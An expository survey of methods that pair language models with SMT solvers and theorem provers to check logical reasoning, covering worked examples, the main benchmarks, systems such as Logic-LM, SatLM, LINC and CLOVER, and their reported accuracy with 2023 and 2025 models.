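# Checking Language Model Reasoning with SMT Solvers: Methods, Benchmark Results and Limits

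## How a solver checks a claim written in ordinary language

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas, including formulas about numbers, can all be true together. Engineers use SMT solvers mainly to find faults in software and hardware. Since about 2023, researchers have also paired them with large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The language model translates English sentences into formulas, a step called formalization, and the solver checks whether a claim follows from the premises. The most commonly used solver in this work is Microsoft's Z3.

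A language model usually writes out its reasoning in ordinary language (its chain of thought) before it answers, but the answer sometimes does not follow from that reasoning, as Pan, Albalak and colleagues note in *LOGIC-LM* (2023). Pairing the model with a solver addresses this weakness because a solver applies fixed rules. But a solver works only on formulas, so the model must first translate each sentence into one. If it mistranslates a sentence, the solver reasons correctly from the wrong premise, and its output may not reveal the error.

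### SAT and SMT

The simpler problem is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. Its formulas contain only variables that are true or false, joined by "and", "or" and "not". The formulas "p or q" and "not p" form a satisfiable set, because making p false and q true satisfies both. Adding "not q" makes the set unsatisfiable, because no choice of values satisfies all three. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations of values, which is far too many to try one by one once n reaches a few hundred. A SAT solver instead picks a value for one variable, works out what that choice forces elsewhere, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction, called a conflict. Modern solvers record the choices that caused each conflict so that they avoid repeating that combination.

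SMT adds formulas whose truth depends on what they mean, such as "x > 3". Suppose x and y are whole numbers, and the solver has to satisfy both "x > 3" and "x < 2 or y = x + 1". It first treats the three small formulas as plain true-or-false variables and looks for a combination that satisfies both conditions. It may start by making "x > 3" and "x < 2" true. An arithmetic component rejects this pair, and the solver adds a rule that the two cannot both be true. It then tries making "x > 3" and "y = x + 1" true and "x < 2" false. The arithmetic component accepts this combination, since x = 4 and y = 5 satisfy it, and the solver reports "satisfiable".

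The third possible outcome is that Z3 returns "unknown" or runs out of time. This can happen when a formula is about "all" or "some" members of an unlimited domain, because no procedure can decide every such formula.

### Two queries for every claim

An SMT solver checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Determining whether a claim follows from premises takes two queries.

The solver checks a claim with two queries. The first combines the premises with the claim. If it is unsatisfiable, the premises and the claim cannot all be true, and the verdict is "contradicted". The second combines the premises with the negation of the claim. If it is unsatisfiable, the claim must be true whenever the premises are, and the verdict is "entailed". Logicians call this way of proving a claim refutation. If both queries are satisfiable, the premises neither prove the claim nor rule it out,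 and the verdict is "possible".

Both queries can also come back unsatisfiable. The premises then contradict each other, so every claim follows from them. In *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024) record such cases as errors rather than answers. A system that ran only the refutation query would miss the contradiction and report the claim as "entailed".

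In a small example, Ana, Ben and Cy each give a talk, in positions 1 to 3. Ana speaks before Ben, and Ben is not last. If a, b and c are their positions, the premises become three constraints: a, b and c are different whole numbers from 1 to 3; a < b; and b ≠ 3. The first constraint alone allows six orders.

| Order | Ana before Ben | Ben not last |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Cy | yes | yes |
| Ana, Cy, Ben | yes | no |
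| Ben, Ana, Cy | no | yes |
| Ben, Cy, Ana | no | yes |
| Cy, Ana, Ben | yes | no |
| Cy, Ben, Ana | no | yes |

Only the order Ana, Ben, Cy satisfies the premises. Adding the claim "Ana is first", or a = 1, to the premises gives a satisfiable set, since that order fits. Adding its negation, a ≠ 1, puts Ana in position 2 or 3. Ben speaks after Ana, so Ben would have to be third, which b ≠ 3 rules out. This second set is unsatisfiable, so the claim is entailed. For "Cy is second", or c = 2, adding the claim itself makes the set unsatisfiable. Ana and Ben would have to take positions 1 and 3, and Ben, who speaks later, would be third. The premise b ≠ 3 rules this out, so the claim is contradicted.

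A solver can also return the formulas responsible for a contradiction, a so-called unsat core: a subset that is already unsatisfiable by itself. For "Ana is first" the core consists of a < b, b ≠ 3, the negated claim and the limits on the positions. The premise that all three positions differ plays no part in it. (A related device, the minimal correction subset, identifies claims to remove so that the rest becomes consistent; it belongs to a system called VERGE, described later.)

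Suppose next that the language model omits the sentence about Ben not being last. Three orders remain: Ana, Ben, Cy; Ana, Cy, Ben; and Cy, Ana, Ben. "Ana is first" holds in two of them and fails in the third, so the verdict changes from entailed to possible. "Cy is second" also becomes possible. Both verdicts are correct for the constraints the solver received.

If the premises are consistent, leaving one out can only weaken a verdict in this way, but a wrong premise can reverse it. If the model had written b < a for "Ana speaks before Ben", the three remaining orders would all put Ana second or third, and the solver would report "Ana is first" as contradicted. Pan and colleagues describe a similar error, in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, confused "below" with "above" and wrote an inequality in the wrong direction.

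Unstated premises are even easier to lose. The story about the speakers leaves out the premise that two people cannot share a slot. Without it, "Ana is first" is still entailed, as the unsat core suggested, but "Cy is second" is no longer contradicted, because Cy could share position 2 with Ben. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024) give a scheduling example in *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods*. David is free for a meeting on Monday or Tuesday, Emma on Tuesday or Wednesday, and Alex on Tuesday or Thursday. The model's first Z3 formulas include the days each person might be free but omit that they are busy on all other days, so the formulas permit a Monday meeting. Once the model adds the missing constraints, Tuesday is the only day left.

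Other sentences are hard to translate because they are vague. "Ben speaks soon after Ana" could be written as b = a + 1, so that "soon after" means "immediately after", or as a < b ≤ a + 2, which in a programme of three talks means only "after". The solver can handle either formula exactly, but neither the solver nor the English sentence determines which one to use.

### Finding an answer, checking an answer, checking the steps

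Researchers put solvers to three different uses, and a result about one of them does not carry over to the others.

In Logic-LM, a system by Pan and colleagues, the language model translates the problem and the question for the solver, the solver computes the answer, and a final component puts that answer into words. The model doesn't solve the problem itself, so there is no second answer whose disagreement with the solver's might reveal a translation error.

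A solver can instead check an answer that the model has reached by its own reasoning. If the model's answer is "Ana is first", the system translates that claim together with the premises, and the two queries decide whether to accept it. A wrong answer is accepted only if the translation contains an error that happens to support it. This is less likely than a single error, but it can happen when the same model misreads the same sentence in both its reasoning and its translation. A bad translation can also cause a correct answer to be rejected. Zhang and colleagues propose comparing the solver's result with the model's reasoning in plain language and having several models debate any disagreement. This method treats a mismatch as a sign that one of the two is wrong, without assuming which.

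The most demanding use is to check each step of the reasoning. Suppose a model writes, "Ana speaks before Ben, so Ana is first." The step is invalid because Ana also speaks before Ben in the order Cy, Ana, Ben. A check of the answer alone would still accept the conclusion, which is true in the example. A step checker catches the error only if it tests the step against just the premise that the model cited. If it uses all the premises, the step passes, since the conclusion follows from the full set.

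In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) used an early form of step checking that relied on a parser and fixed rules of deduction instead of an SMT solver. They turned each sentence of a model's chain of thought into a formula and tested whether it was provable from the sentences before it. They also checked whether each step helped to prove the goal. If the goal is to show that Fae the cat is not herbivorous, "Fae is a mammal" may follow from the premises without helping to prove it. The models they studied, from the GPT-3 generation, were good at single valid steps but often picked the wrong one when several were available. A solver that tests only validity would have accepted those unhelpful steps.

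### The benchmarks

Experiments in this field use a fairly small number of test sets, which differ in how natural their English is and how much the text leaves unstated. Both matter a great deal for translation.

ProofWriter and PrOntoQA use synthetic rules. For ProofWriter, Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) used programs to generate small sets of facts and rules in templated English. In one item, shortened here, Charlie is blue and big, blue people are kind, kind people are young, and anyone big and young is quiet. The question is whether Charlie is quiet, which takes three inferences to prove. Questions need up to five inferences and come in two versions. In the open-world version, the answers are true, false and unknown, which correspond to entailed, contradicted and possible. In the closed-world version, anything that the rules cannot prove counts as false. SMT solvers do not make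 this assumption by default, so the formalization has to encode it.

PrOntoQA, which Saparov and He built for their step analysis, is narrower. Every question can be answered by applying one rule repeatedly. For example, if all cats are carnivores and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore. The usual test version replaces the animals with invented ones so that prior knowledge about cats doesn't help. In an item that Lam and colleagues reproduce, Wren is a tumpus, every tumpus is a wumpus, every wumpus is a rompus, every rompus is an impus, every impus is a dumpus, and no dumpus is metallic. The task is to decide whether the statement "Wren is not metallic" is true, which it is. The item also includes an irrelevant sentence about metallic zumpuses as a distractor.

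*FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to real prose. People with training in logic wrote about 1,430 conclusions on 487 sets of premises, each with a translation into first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some" and properties of things. One story lists six types of wild turkey and states that Tom is a wild turkey but belongs to none of the first five types. "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is true, "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is false, and "Joey is a wild turkey" is unknown. Even in this simple-looking item, Lam and colleagues found a model splitting "Eastern wild turkey" into two properties, being Eastern and being a wild turkey. The annotators also had to add common knowledge that the proofs required, for instance that if one place is inside a second and the second is inside a third, the first is inside the third.

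LogicalDeduction contains ordering puzzles, and ZebraLogic contains grid puzzles. LogicalDeduction is part of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Each item asks for the order of three, five or seven objects and has exactly one correct option. Alkhairy, Homer and O'Connor (2025), in *A Semantic Parsing Algorithm to Solve Linear Ordering Problems*, quote an item in which the truck is the newest of three vehicles at an antique car show and the sedan is older than the convertible, so the convertible is the second-newest. Their program, which combines a hand-built parser with a logic engine and uses no language model, solves every item. The deduction is therefore easy for a machine, and any errors a solver-based system makes on this benchmark must come from translating the puzzles into logic.

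*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) requires harder deductions. Its 1,000 generated puzzles involve matching people, drinks, hobbies and so on to a row of houses. The sample puzzle has three houses and these clues: Arnold is not in the first house; Eric drinks milk; Arnold drinks water; the photographer is not in the first house; the cook lives directly left of the milk drinker; the milk drinker is not in the second house. The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left and is not in the second house, so must be in the third. This puts Eric in the third house and the cook in the second, and the rest follows. Without the clues, the sample has 216 possible grids. The largest puzzles, with six houses and six attributes, have about 10¹⁷. Lin and colleagues also measure difficulty by counting the conflicts Z3 runs into while solving a puzzle.

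Even these tidy clues leave a premise unstated. The printed formula for the clue about the cook covers only houses with a neighbour on the right, so it does not exclude a cook in the third house. With the cook there, the puzzle has several solutions. Lin and colleagues point out in a footnote that such positional rules have to be added to the clues.

*AR-LSAT* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) collects 2,046 "analytical reasoning" questions from the American law school admission tests held between 1991 and 2016. The questions require no legal or other outside knowledge. In one of them, five students perform in a recital. Ginny performs before Fernando, Kevin performs before Hakim and Juanita, and Hakim performs right before or right after Fernando. The test taker has to pick the possible order from five options, and the correct one is Kevin, Ginny, Juanita, Fernando, Hakim. About a quarter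 of the test questions are about what could be true or false, and another quarter are about what must be true or false, so the two queries match the exam's wording almost word for word. An option could be true if it is satisfiable together with the rules, and it must be true if its negation is not satisfiable together with them.

The SARA dataset is based on actual law. In *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020), Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme simplified nine sections of the US federal tax code and wrote 376 short cases about them. In 276 cases, the task is to judge whether a statement follows, such as that a particular subsection on marital status applies to Alice for 2018. The other 100 ask how much tax somebody owes. *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) counts 193 of the 276 judgement cases as involving numbers, which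 favours a solver that can do arithmetic. Holzenberger and colleagues also translated the statutes and cases by hand into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules, and the resulting program answers every case correctly. They had to add some information that the statutes leave out, such as that a marriage ends when a spouse dies. The dataset is still used for testing, for example in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025). However, it is easier than the real tax code because the simplification removed ambiguities as well as length.

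*ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) compares each of 607 real non-disclosure agreements with the same 17 statements and labels each statement as entailed, contradicted or not mentioned. One agreement limits access to the recipient's "Representatives", which allows sharing with third parties only if a definition elsewhere in the document extends the word to, say, professional advisers. Contracts also often forbid something in general and then permit it by exception, sometimes pages later, so a translation of one clause alone can state the opposite of what the contract provides. The labels record how annotators read the documents, which is not quite the same as strict entailment. The discussion of legal text covers a later relabelling.

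### Accuracy, execution rate, precision and coverage

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a system answers correctly. It has to be judged against the score from guessing, which is half on PrOntoQA and a fifth on AR-LSAT. Benchmarks also differ in what they count as correct. A ZebraLogic grid normally counts only if every cell is right, while a SARA tax amount counts if it is off by less than 10 percent or $5,000, whichever is larger.

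Execution rate is the share of translations that the solver can run without a syntax error or an undefined term. A translation can run and still misstate the original claim, for example by reversing an inequality.

A formal check's coverage is the share of claims, steps or answers on which it returns a usable verdict, and its precision is the share of correct answers among those that pass. Neither number is very informative without the other. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. The check reaches a verdict on 200 of the answers, so coverage is 20 percent. It passes 150, of which 147 are correct, so precision is 98 percent. It rejects the other 50, of which 5 were correct. The remaining 800 answers, 548 right and 252 wrong, get no verdict.

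The check helps a lot if a user can work with only the 150 approved answers, 98 percent of which are correct, but it helps little if every question needs an answer. Discarding the 50 rejected answers and keeping the rest leaves 950, of which 695 are correct, or 73 percent. This raises accuracy by only about three points, and on fewer questions. The 98 percent also slightly overstates the check's benefit, because the 200 answers it could handle were to easier questions than average. The model got 152 of those right without the check, so the 98 percent should be compared with 76 percent.

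Lam and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, translate 200 FOLIO questions so that Z3 and Prover9, a theorem prover for first-order logic, could answer them. Only 80 of the Z3 translations ran, but 72 of those (90 percent) gave the correct answer. With Prover9, 168 ran and 133 of those (79 percent) gave the correct answer. Prover9 was therefore more accurate over all 200 questions, at 66.5 percent against 36 percent for Z3, but when Z3 did return an answer, it was more likely to be correct.

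These accuracy figures count a question as unanswered when its translation fails. Pan and colleagues' Logic-LM instead uses the language model's own chain of thought when the solver cannot run a formula. Its accuracy therefore combines answers derived by the solver with answers from the language model alone, and only the execution rate shows the proportion of each.

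## Translating the whole problem: Logic-LM, SatLM and LINC

In 2023, three research groups independently named their systems Logic-LM, SatLM and LINC and published much the same idea within a few months. In all three, the language model only translates the problem, and a solver finds the answer. The systems differ in the language the model writes, the solver, and what happens when a translation fails. Their scores were obtained with the models of that year. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) found gains of less than one point on standard benchmarks with strong recent models.

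### From the sentences to an answer

Logic-LM, published in May 2023, uses four solvers. For PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, the model writes facts and if-then rules for Pyke, a program that derives new facts from known ones. For FOLIO, it writes first-order logic for Prover9. For LogicalDeduction, it lists the objects, their possible positions and the constraints, and a small Python package searches for arrangements that fit. Logic-LM uses Z3 only for AR-LSAT. The prompt describes the grammar of the target language and includes a few sample translations, with each formula next to its sentence.

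Pan and colleagues also read off the answer differently for each solver. Prover9 returns a verdict directly. For an ordering puzzle, the package returns every arrangement that satisfies the constraints, and fixed rules find the option that matches. On AR-LSAT, Z3 tests the options one at a time. For a question about which of five interns cannot be assigned to Tuscany, the translation adds each assignment to the rules in turn, and the answer is the intern whose assignment makes the rules unsatisfiable.

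In *SatLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) use Z3 for every task. The model writes constraints in simplified Python, with the original sentences as comments, and a short program converts the result into Z3 code. They chose Python because models see so much of it in training, and they found that the comments made the translations more accurate. In earlier systems, the model had to plan the solution because it wrote a program that computed the answer step by step, whereas in SatLM it only has to state the constraints.

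An example from the SatLM prompt for law school questions shows the difference. A doctor prescribes exactly five of nine treatments: antibiotics F, G and H, diets M, N and O, and therapies U, V and W. The conditions allow at most two antibiotics and require exactly one diet, and V requires both H and M. If the doctor prescribes O, which two other treatments must the doctor also prescribe? The translation consists of the conditions and one formula per answer option, such as "if O, then U and W". Z3 then checks which option follows from the conditions. The answer is U and W, because prescribing O excludes M and therefore V, and with one diet and at most two antibiotics, the doctor needs both remaining therapies to reach five treatments.

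Even this hand-written example contains a translation error. The first option is the pair F and M, but its printed formula refers to U and V. Z3 could not detect the error, which is harmless here because neither pair is the answer.

*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, October 2023) has the model translate each problem into first-order logic ten times, with some randomness. Prover9 returns true, false or uncertain for each translation, and the most common result becomes the answer.

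### What happens when a translation fails

If a solver rejects a formula, Logic-LM can return the error message to the model together with the faulty formula and some examples of common mistakes and their remedies. In one case GPT-4 translated "Subway has a rating greater than 9" with a variable for the rating that no part of the formula introduced. A valid version treats "has a rating above 9" as a single property. The loop, which Pan and colleagues call self-refinement, stops when the formula runs or the system reaches a maximum number of rounds. If the formula still fails, the system answers by chain of thought. (Lam and colleagues also mention random guessing as a fallback in work of this kind.)

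An error message indicates that a formula is invalid, but not whether a valid formula matches the sentence. A repair can even turn "no young person teaches" into "all young people teach". Refinement raised the share of executable translations by GPT-4 on FOLIO from 79.9 to 85.8 percent, but accuracy on the executable ones fell from 80.4 to 79.9 percent.

SatLM gives no answer when a translation looks faulty. Besides errors and timeouts, the signs of a fault are unsatisfiable constraints, which means that some of them conflict, and several possible answers, which means that a constraint is probably missing. In a word problem from the SatLM tests, a dog is 30 inches long, its tail is half the length of its body, and its head is a sixth the length of its body. The model instead made the tail half and the head a sixth of the dog's full length, and wrote that the tail and head together make up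 that length. Z3 reported a conflict because 15 and 5 do not add up to 30.

Other mistranslations produce no warning. In another problem, someone rings a small bell "4 times more than 1/3 as often" as a big one, and the two bells ring a total of 52 times. The model multiplied by four instead of adding four. The resulting constraints have exactly one solution, about 22.3 rings of the big bell, but the right answer is 36.

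Abstaining made the remaining answers more reliable. On CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships, SatLM answered 76 percent of the questions and got 90 percent of those right. A system that wrote ordinary programs answered 80 percent and got 74 percent of those right.

LINC relies on a vote over ten attempts. Its translations contained syntax errors in 13 percent of cases with GPT-4, 24 percent with GPT-3.5 and 38 percent with StarCoder+, a much smaller open model, but at least one of the ten is likely to run. Olausson and colleagues found that more votes helped LINC on FOLIO, especially with the weaker models, but did not help chain of thought. Voting does not correct a misreading that the model repeats in most of its attempts.

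### Accuracy with the models of 2023

The table gives the percent accuracy reported in the original papers, with chain of thought first and the solver-based system second. Logic-LM's figures are from before self-refinement and include answers from its fallback to chain of thought.

| System and model | ProofWriter | FOLIO | LogicalDeduction | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM, GPT-3.5 (May 2023) | 48.3 → 71.5 | 57.8 → 61.3 | 48.3 → 62.0 | 22.5 → 25.5 |
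| Logic-LM, GPT-4 (May 2023) | 68.1 → 79.7 | 70.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 87.6 | 35.1 → 43.0 |
| SatLM, code-davinci-002 (May 2023) | 80.1 → 99.7 | not tested | not tested | 23.5 → 35.0 |
| LINC, GPT-4 (October 2023) | about 72 → 98.3 | 75.3 → 72.5 | not tested | not tested |

In the ProofWriter column, SatLM's 99.7 percent, obtained with an OpenAI model for code, is not directly comparable with the other two scores. SatLM was tested on the closed-world version of the task, while Logic-LM and LINC were tested on the open-world version.

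The solver helped most on ProofWriter, and its advantage grew with the length of the proof. Logic-LM beat chain of thought by 7 percent on questions that needed no inference and by 39 percent on the set needing up to five inferences. In the LINC experiments, GPT-3.5 with chain of thought did no better than guessing once a proof took more than one step, but with Prover9 it was nearly perfect at every depth. StarCoder+ with Prover9 even beat GPT-4 with chain of thought by ten points. The growing advantage makes sense because a longer proof is harder for a model to carry out but does not make each sentence much harder to translate.

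The results on FOLIO are much less clear. Logic-LM and LINC both paired GPT-4 with Prover9, yet Logic-LM gained eight points over chain of thought while LINC lost three, a loss that was not statistically significant. Logic-LM's fallback to chain of thought probably explains part of this gap. Prover9 could run about 80 percent of Logic-LM's formulas, and 80 percent of those gave correct answers, which accounts for 64 of Logic-LM's 79 points. The other 15 came from the fallback, which LINC did not have. The two chain-of-thought baselines also differ by five points, and Olausson and colleagues removed 22 faulty questions from LINC's test set. I would not infer from these results that a solver improved GPT-4's reasoning on FOLIO.

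On PrOntoQA, GPT-4 scored 98.8 percent with chain of thought and 83.2 percent with Logic-LM, even though the solver could run every translation. Pan and colleagues' headline improvement over chain of thought, 18.4 percent, is an average relative gain across three models and five benchmarks. For GPT-4, the relative gain is 10.4 percent, or about five percentage points.

Two ablations measure how much of the gain comes from the solver. Olausson and colleagues had the models write the formulas and then judge the conclusion without Prover9, which worked no better than asking for the answer directly. Ye and colleagues ran a similar test on word problems that require systems of equations. The model scored 46.5 percent with ordinary chain of thought, 54.5 percent when it wrote out the constraints and then solved them in words, and 69.4 percent when Z3 solved them. So about a third of the improvement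 came from writing out the constraints and two thirds from the solver. Of 40 cases that only Z3 solved, 29 failed without it because the model planned the solution badly, and 11 because it miscalculated.

### Why AR-LSAT resisted

On the law school questions, chain of thought with GPT-3.5 or code-davinci-002 scored little better than the 20 percent expected from guessing, and even GPT-4 reached only 35 percent. Three of the SatLM researchers each wrote a chain-of-thought prompt, and all three prompts scored about 20 percent. SatLM scored 35 percent, or 37.4 percent with a vote over five attempts, beating the previous best of 30.9 percent, which came from a model trained on these questions. Logic-LM with GPT-4 reached 43 percent, which still left more than half of the answers wrong.

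Logic-LM's execution rates show where the trouble lay. Arrows mark the change after self-refinement.

| Benchmark | Formulas that ran, GPT-3.5 | Formulas that ran, GPT-4 | Correct among those that ran, GPT-4 before refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 99.4% → 100% | 100% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter | 87.3% → 95.6% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| LogicalDeduction | 100% | 100% | 87.6% |
| FOLIO | 66.7% → 84.3% | 79.9% → 85.8% | 80.4% |
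| AR-LSAT | 11.3% → 21.8% | 32.6% → 39.8% | 60.0% |

The first three benchmarks consist mostly of generated text with a narrow range of sentence patterns. Exam authors write more freely, and a condition such as "Xena and exactly three other technicians repair radios" requires the model to express a count as well as a fact. Z3 could run GPT-4's code for only a third of the exam questions.

Z3 ran on 32.6 percent of the AR-LSAT questions and got 60 percent of them right, which accounts for about 20 points of Logic-LM's 43 percent accuracy. The other 23 points, more than half of its correct answers, came from chain of thought. Z3's 60 percent was far above the 35 percent that chain of thought scored on the whole test, but the questions that GPT-4 managed to translate may have been the easier ones.

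### Different mistakes from chain of thought

GPT-4 did about equally well on FOLIO with and without Prover9, so Olausson and colleagues could compare the errors. Most of LINC's errors came from information lost in translating the text into formulas. In one story, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read "Walden". The formulas omitted that Harry is a person, so Prover9 could not prove that he gained knowledge. In another, the model turned "was a Nazi German politician" into a single property, so "was German" no longer followed.

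With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4 made errors in deduction. In one case it noted that nothing in the premises suggested that platypuses are reptiles, then called the statement false when the correct answer was "uncertain". It also applied a rule in reverse. Given that students with an F1 visa have to apply for permission to work and that Mike has to apply, it concluded that Mike has an F1 visa.

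If the premises are consistent, leaving one out can change a verdict from true or false to "uncertain" but can't reverse it, as the example of the three speakers showed. LINC's results fit this pattern. It returned "uncertain" for 57 percent of the questions, compared with 41 percent for chain of thought. Its true and false answers were correct 93 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for chain of thought. But it found only 60 percent of the true and false cases, while chain of thought found 75 percent.

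The two methods also failed on mostly different questions. At least one was wrong on 74 of the 182 questions, but both were wrong on only 21, and 16 of those were ambiguous or faulty. A perfect method of choosing between the two answers would therefore have scored 88 percent, well above the 75 percent of chain of thought alone. Nobody had such a method, and the comparison covers one model and one dataset. Still, this difference in errors is a better argument for combining a solver with a model's own reasoning than any of the accuracy gains on FOLIO.

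### The choice of solver

Since each system used its own solvers, the 2023 results could not separate the value of the method from the value of the tool. Lam and colleagues tested this in 2024 by giving four models the same problems and one sample translation for Z3, Prover9 or Pyke. They allowed no refinement and no fallback. On open-world ProofWriter, accuracy in percent was as follows:

| Model | Z3 | Prover9 | Pyke |
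|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.2 | 95.7 | 79.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.9 | 87.0 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 91.0 | 62.5 | 36.7 |
| Command R+ | 87.0 | 56.7 | 51.5 |

Lam and colleagues report variation of up to 50 percent for a single model, but Gemini's scores in the table differ by even more. The two OpenAI models did best with Prover9, whose input looks much like textbook logic, and the other two did best with Z3. Pyke could not handle FOLIO because it cannot express "either A or B, but not both".

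This casts doubt on comparisons between the 2023 systems. On ProofWriter, Logic-LM scored 79.7 percent with GPT-4 and Pyke, and LINC scored 98.3 percent with GPT-4 and Prover9. A year later, GPT-4o scored 79.2 percent with Pyke and 95.7 percent with Prover9, without voting. The test samples and prompts differ, but the solver seems a more likely explanation for the gap than LINC's vote over ten attempts.

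The scores were also hard to reproduce. When Lam and colleagues reran SatLM on ProofWriter, the share of translations that executed fell from 99 to 20 percent because GPT-3.5 now kept leaving out a closing bracket. Methods of this family also scored low when rerun for the evaluation of VERGE, a later system.

### Later attempts to repair the translation

If most errors arise in translation, that is the step to improve. CLOVER, the system in *Divide and Translate* (2024), breaks a sentence into parts, works out how they depend on each other logically, then translates them and builds up the full formula. For instance, "If Karen binge-watches a Netflix show, she will share it with Lisa" would be split into "x is a Netflix show", "Karen binge-watches x" and "Karen shares x with Lisa", which the conditional then joins.

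CLOVER also checks its translations with two procedures based on satisfiability. A solver can compare two candidate formulas by searching for an assignment that makes one true and the other false. The formulas are equivalent if no such assignment exists. Any assignment it finds describes a concrete situation that a reader can compare with the English sentence. This method cannot reveal a misreading that all the candidates share. CLOVER achieved the best results of its time on seven reasoning benchmarks.

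*Proof of Thought* (2024) changes the translation format by having the model write its reasoning as a single executable program in a JSON-based language. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis, describes this as a way to separate generating ideas from checking the logic. The fixed structure makes missing or misplaced parts easier to catch before the solver runs. This helps with the kind of failure that kept two thirds of GPT-4's AR-LSAT translations from running, but it helps less when a well-formed program contains a wrong premise.

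## Does the solver still help stronger models?

In 2023, the solver improved the results of models that could not reliably complete deductions of more than a few steps. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with four models from 2025: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek Reasoner. With these models, the solver made almost no difference on the standard benchmarks but still helped on longer proofs.

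### One attempt for each method

Logic-LM and LINC combined the solver with repairs, a fallback or voting. These additions can raise accuracy on their own, so comparing a complete system with plain chain of thought does not show how much the solver contributed.

Wang and colleagues therefore gave each method a single attempt. For chain of thought, the model is told to think step by step, writes out its reasoning once and picks an answer. For the solver, the model sees three sample translations and translates the problem once. A fixed program converts the result into input for Z3, Prolog or a constraint package, depending on the benchmark, and the solver runs once. If the translation is invalid, the system guesses at random.

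Guessing at random when a translation fails to run keeps the model's own reasoning out of the solver's score. Suppose a test has three answer options, 90 percent of the translations run, and 95 percent of those give the right answer. The translations that run contribute 85.5 percentage points, and guessing on the other 10 percent of questions adds about 3.3, for a total of about 88.8 percent.

The design may understate what a full system can do, because such a system would fix some failures by showing the model the error message or translating the problem again. Wang and colleagues call their results conservative for this reason. But retries and voting can also help chain of thought, so the gap between the two methods would not necessarily widen.

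### The standard benchmarks are nearly solved

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with chain of thought first and the solver second.

| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.43 → 98.66 (+2.23) | 100 → 100 | 100 → 99.67 (−0.33) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.40 → 98.66 (+0.26) | 100 → 100 | 99.67 → 98.67 (−1.00) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 96.87 → 98.61 (+1.74) | 100 → 100 | 100 → 99.33 (−0.67) |
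| GPT-5 | 98.60 → 98.66 (+0.06) | 100 → 100 | 100 → 99.56 (−0.44) |

On ProofWriter, Logic-LM outscored chain of thought by about 12 points with GPT-4, and CLOVER outscored it by about 19 with GPT-4o. The gap has since closed, mainly because chain-of-thought scores rose from 68 percent for GPT-4 in the Logic-LM experiments to between 96 and 99 percent for the 2025 models.

These differences are too small to mean much. LogicalDeduction has 300 puzzles in this test, so a one-point loss is three puzzles. GPT-5's gain on ProofWriter is smaller than the variation between its runs. When Wang and colleagues added worked examples to the chain-of-thought prompts, every score changed by less than one point, but GPT-5's score on ProofWriter rose to 99.57 percent, higher than the solver's.

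The solver scores on ProofWriter are also very similar. Three of the four models scored 98.66 percent, or about 8 errors in 600 questions, with almost no variation between runs. Different models would be unlikely to make the same number of translation errors by chance, so the errors probably have a common source, such as the conversion program, the way Prolog handles negation, or wrong labels in the benchmark.

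Chain of thought still produces errors of its own, such as adding assumptions that the problem doesn't state. In one ProofWriter item, Bob is smart and smart people are green, and the question is whether Bob is white. Claude Sonnet 4 assumed that a person has only one colour and answered "false", but the correct answer is "unknown".

### Longer proofs

Problems in ProofWriter and PrOntoQA need at most five inferences. To test longer proofs, Wang and colleagues generated new problems with the method behind ProverQA, a 2025 benchmark. A program builds a proof, a prover checks it, and a language model turns the formulas into a story. Because the program builds the proof before the story is written, it can control the proof's length.

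In one of the longest problems, the model must judge the statement that a baker called Mason does not make unfrosted cakes. The statement is true, but GPT-5, working without a solver, returned no reasoning. If Mason made unfrosted cakes and used quality ingredients, he would have authentic desserts, which would bring a reputation, which would bring a popular shop. He has no popular shop, so he can't do both. The text says only that he uses quality ingredients or prepares simple cakes, and most of the proof is needed to rule out the simple cakes. He therefore uses quality ingredients and does not make unfrosted cakes.

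Accuracy in percent fell with the length of the proof for both methods, but more slowly with the solver:

| Inference steps | Chain of thought | With solver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3 | 96.0 | +0.7 |
| 3–5 | 90.0 | 90.7 | +0.7 |
| 6–9 | 78.7 | 84.0 | +5.3 |
| 10–13 | 66.7 | 75.0 | +8.3 |
| 14–17 | 59.3 | 73.7 | +14.3 |

Wang and colleagues summarise the decline as a retention ratio, which is accuracy on the longest proofs divided by accuracy on the shortest. The ratio is 76.7 percent with the solver and 62.2 percent for chain of thought.

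Both methods fail mostly by answering "undetermined". On the longest proofs, chain of thought got 94 percent of the undetermined statements right, but only 43 percent of the true ones and 29 percent of the false ones. The solver pipeline got 98, 58 and 56 percent. Judging by these scores, about 40 percent of the statements at this length are undetermined, so a system that always gave that answer would score about 40 percent. On the true and false statements alone, the solver pipeline leads by about 21 points, 57 percent to 36.

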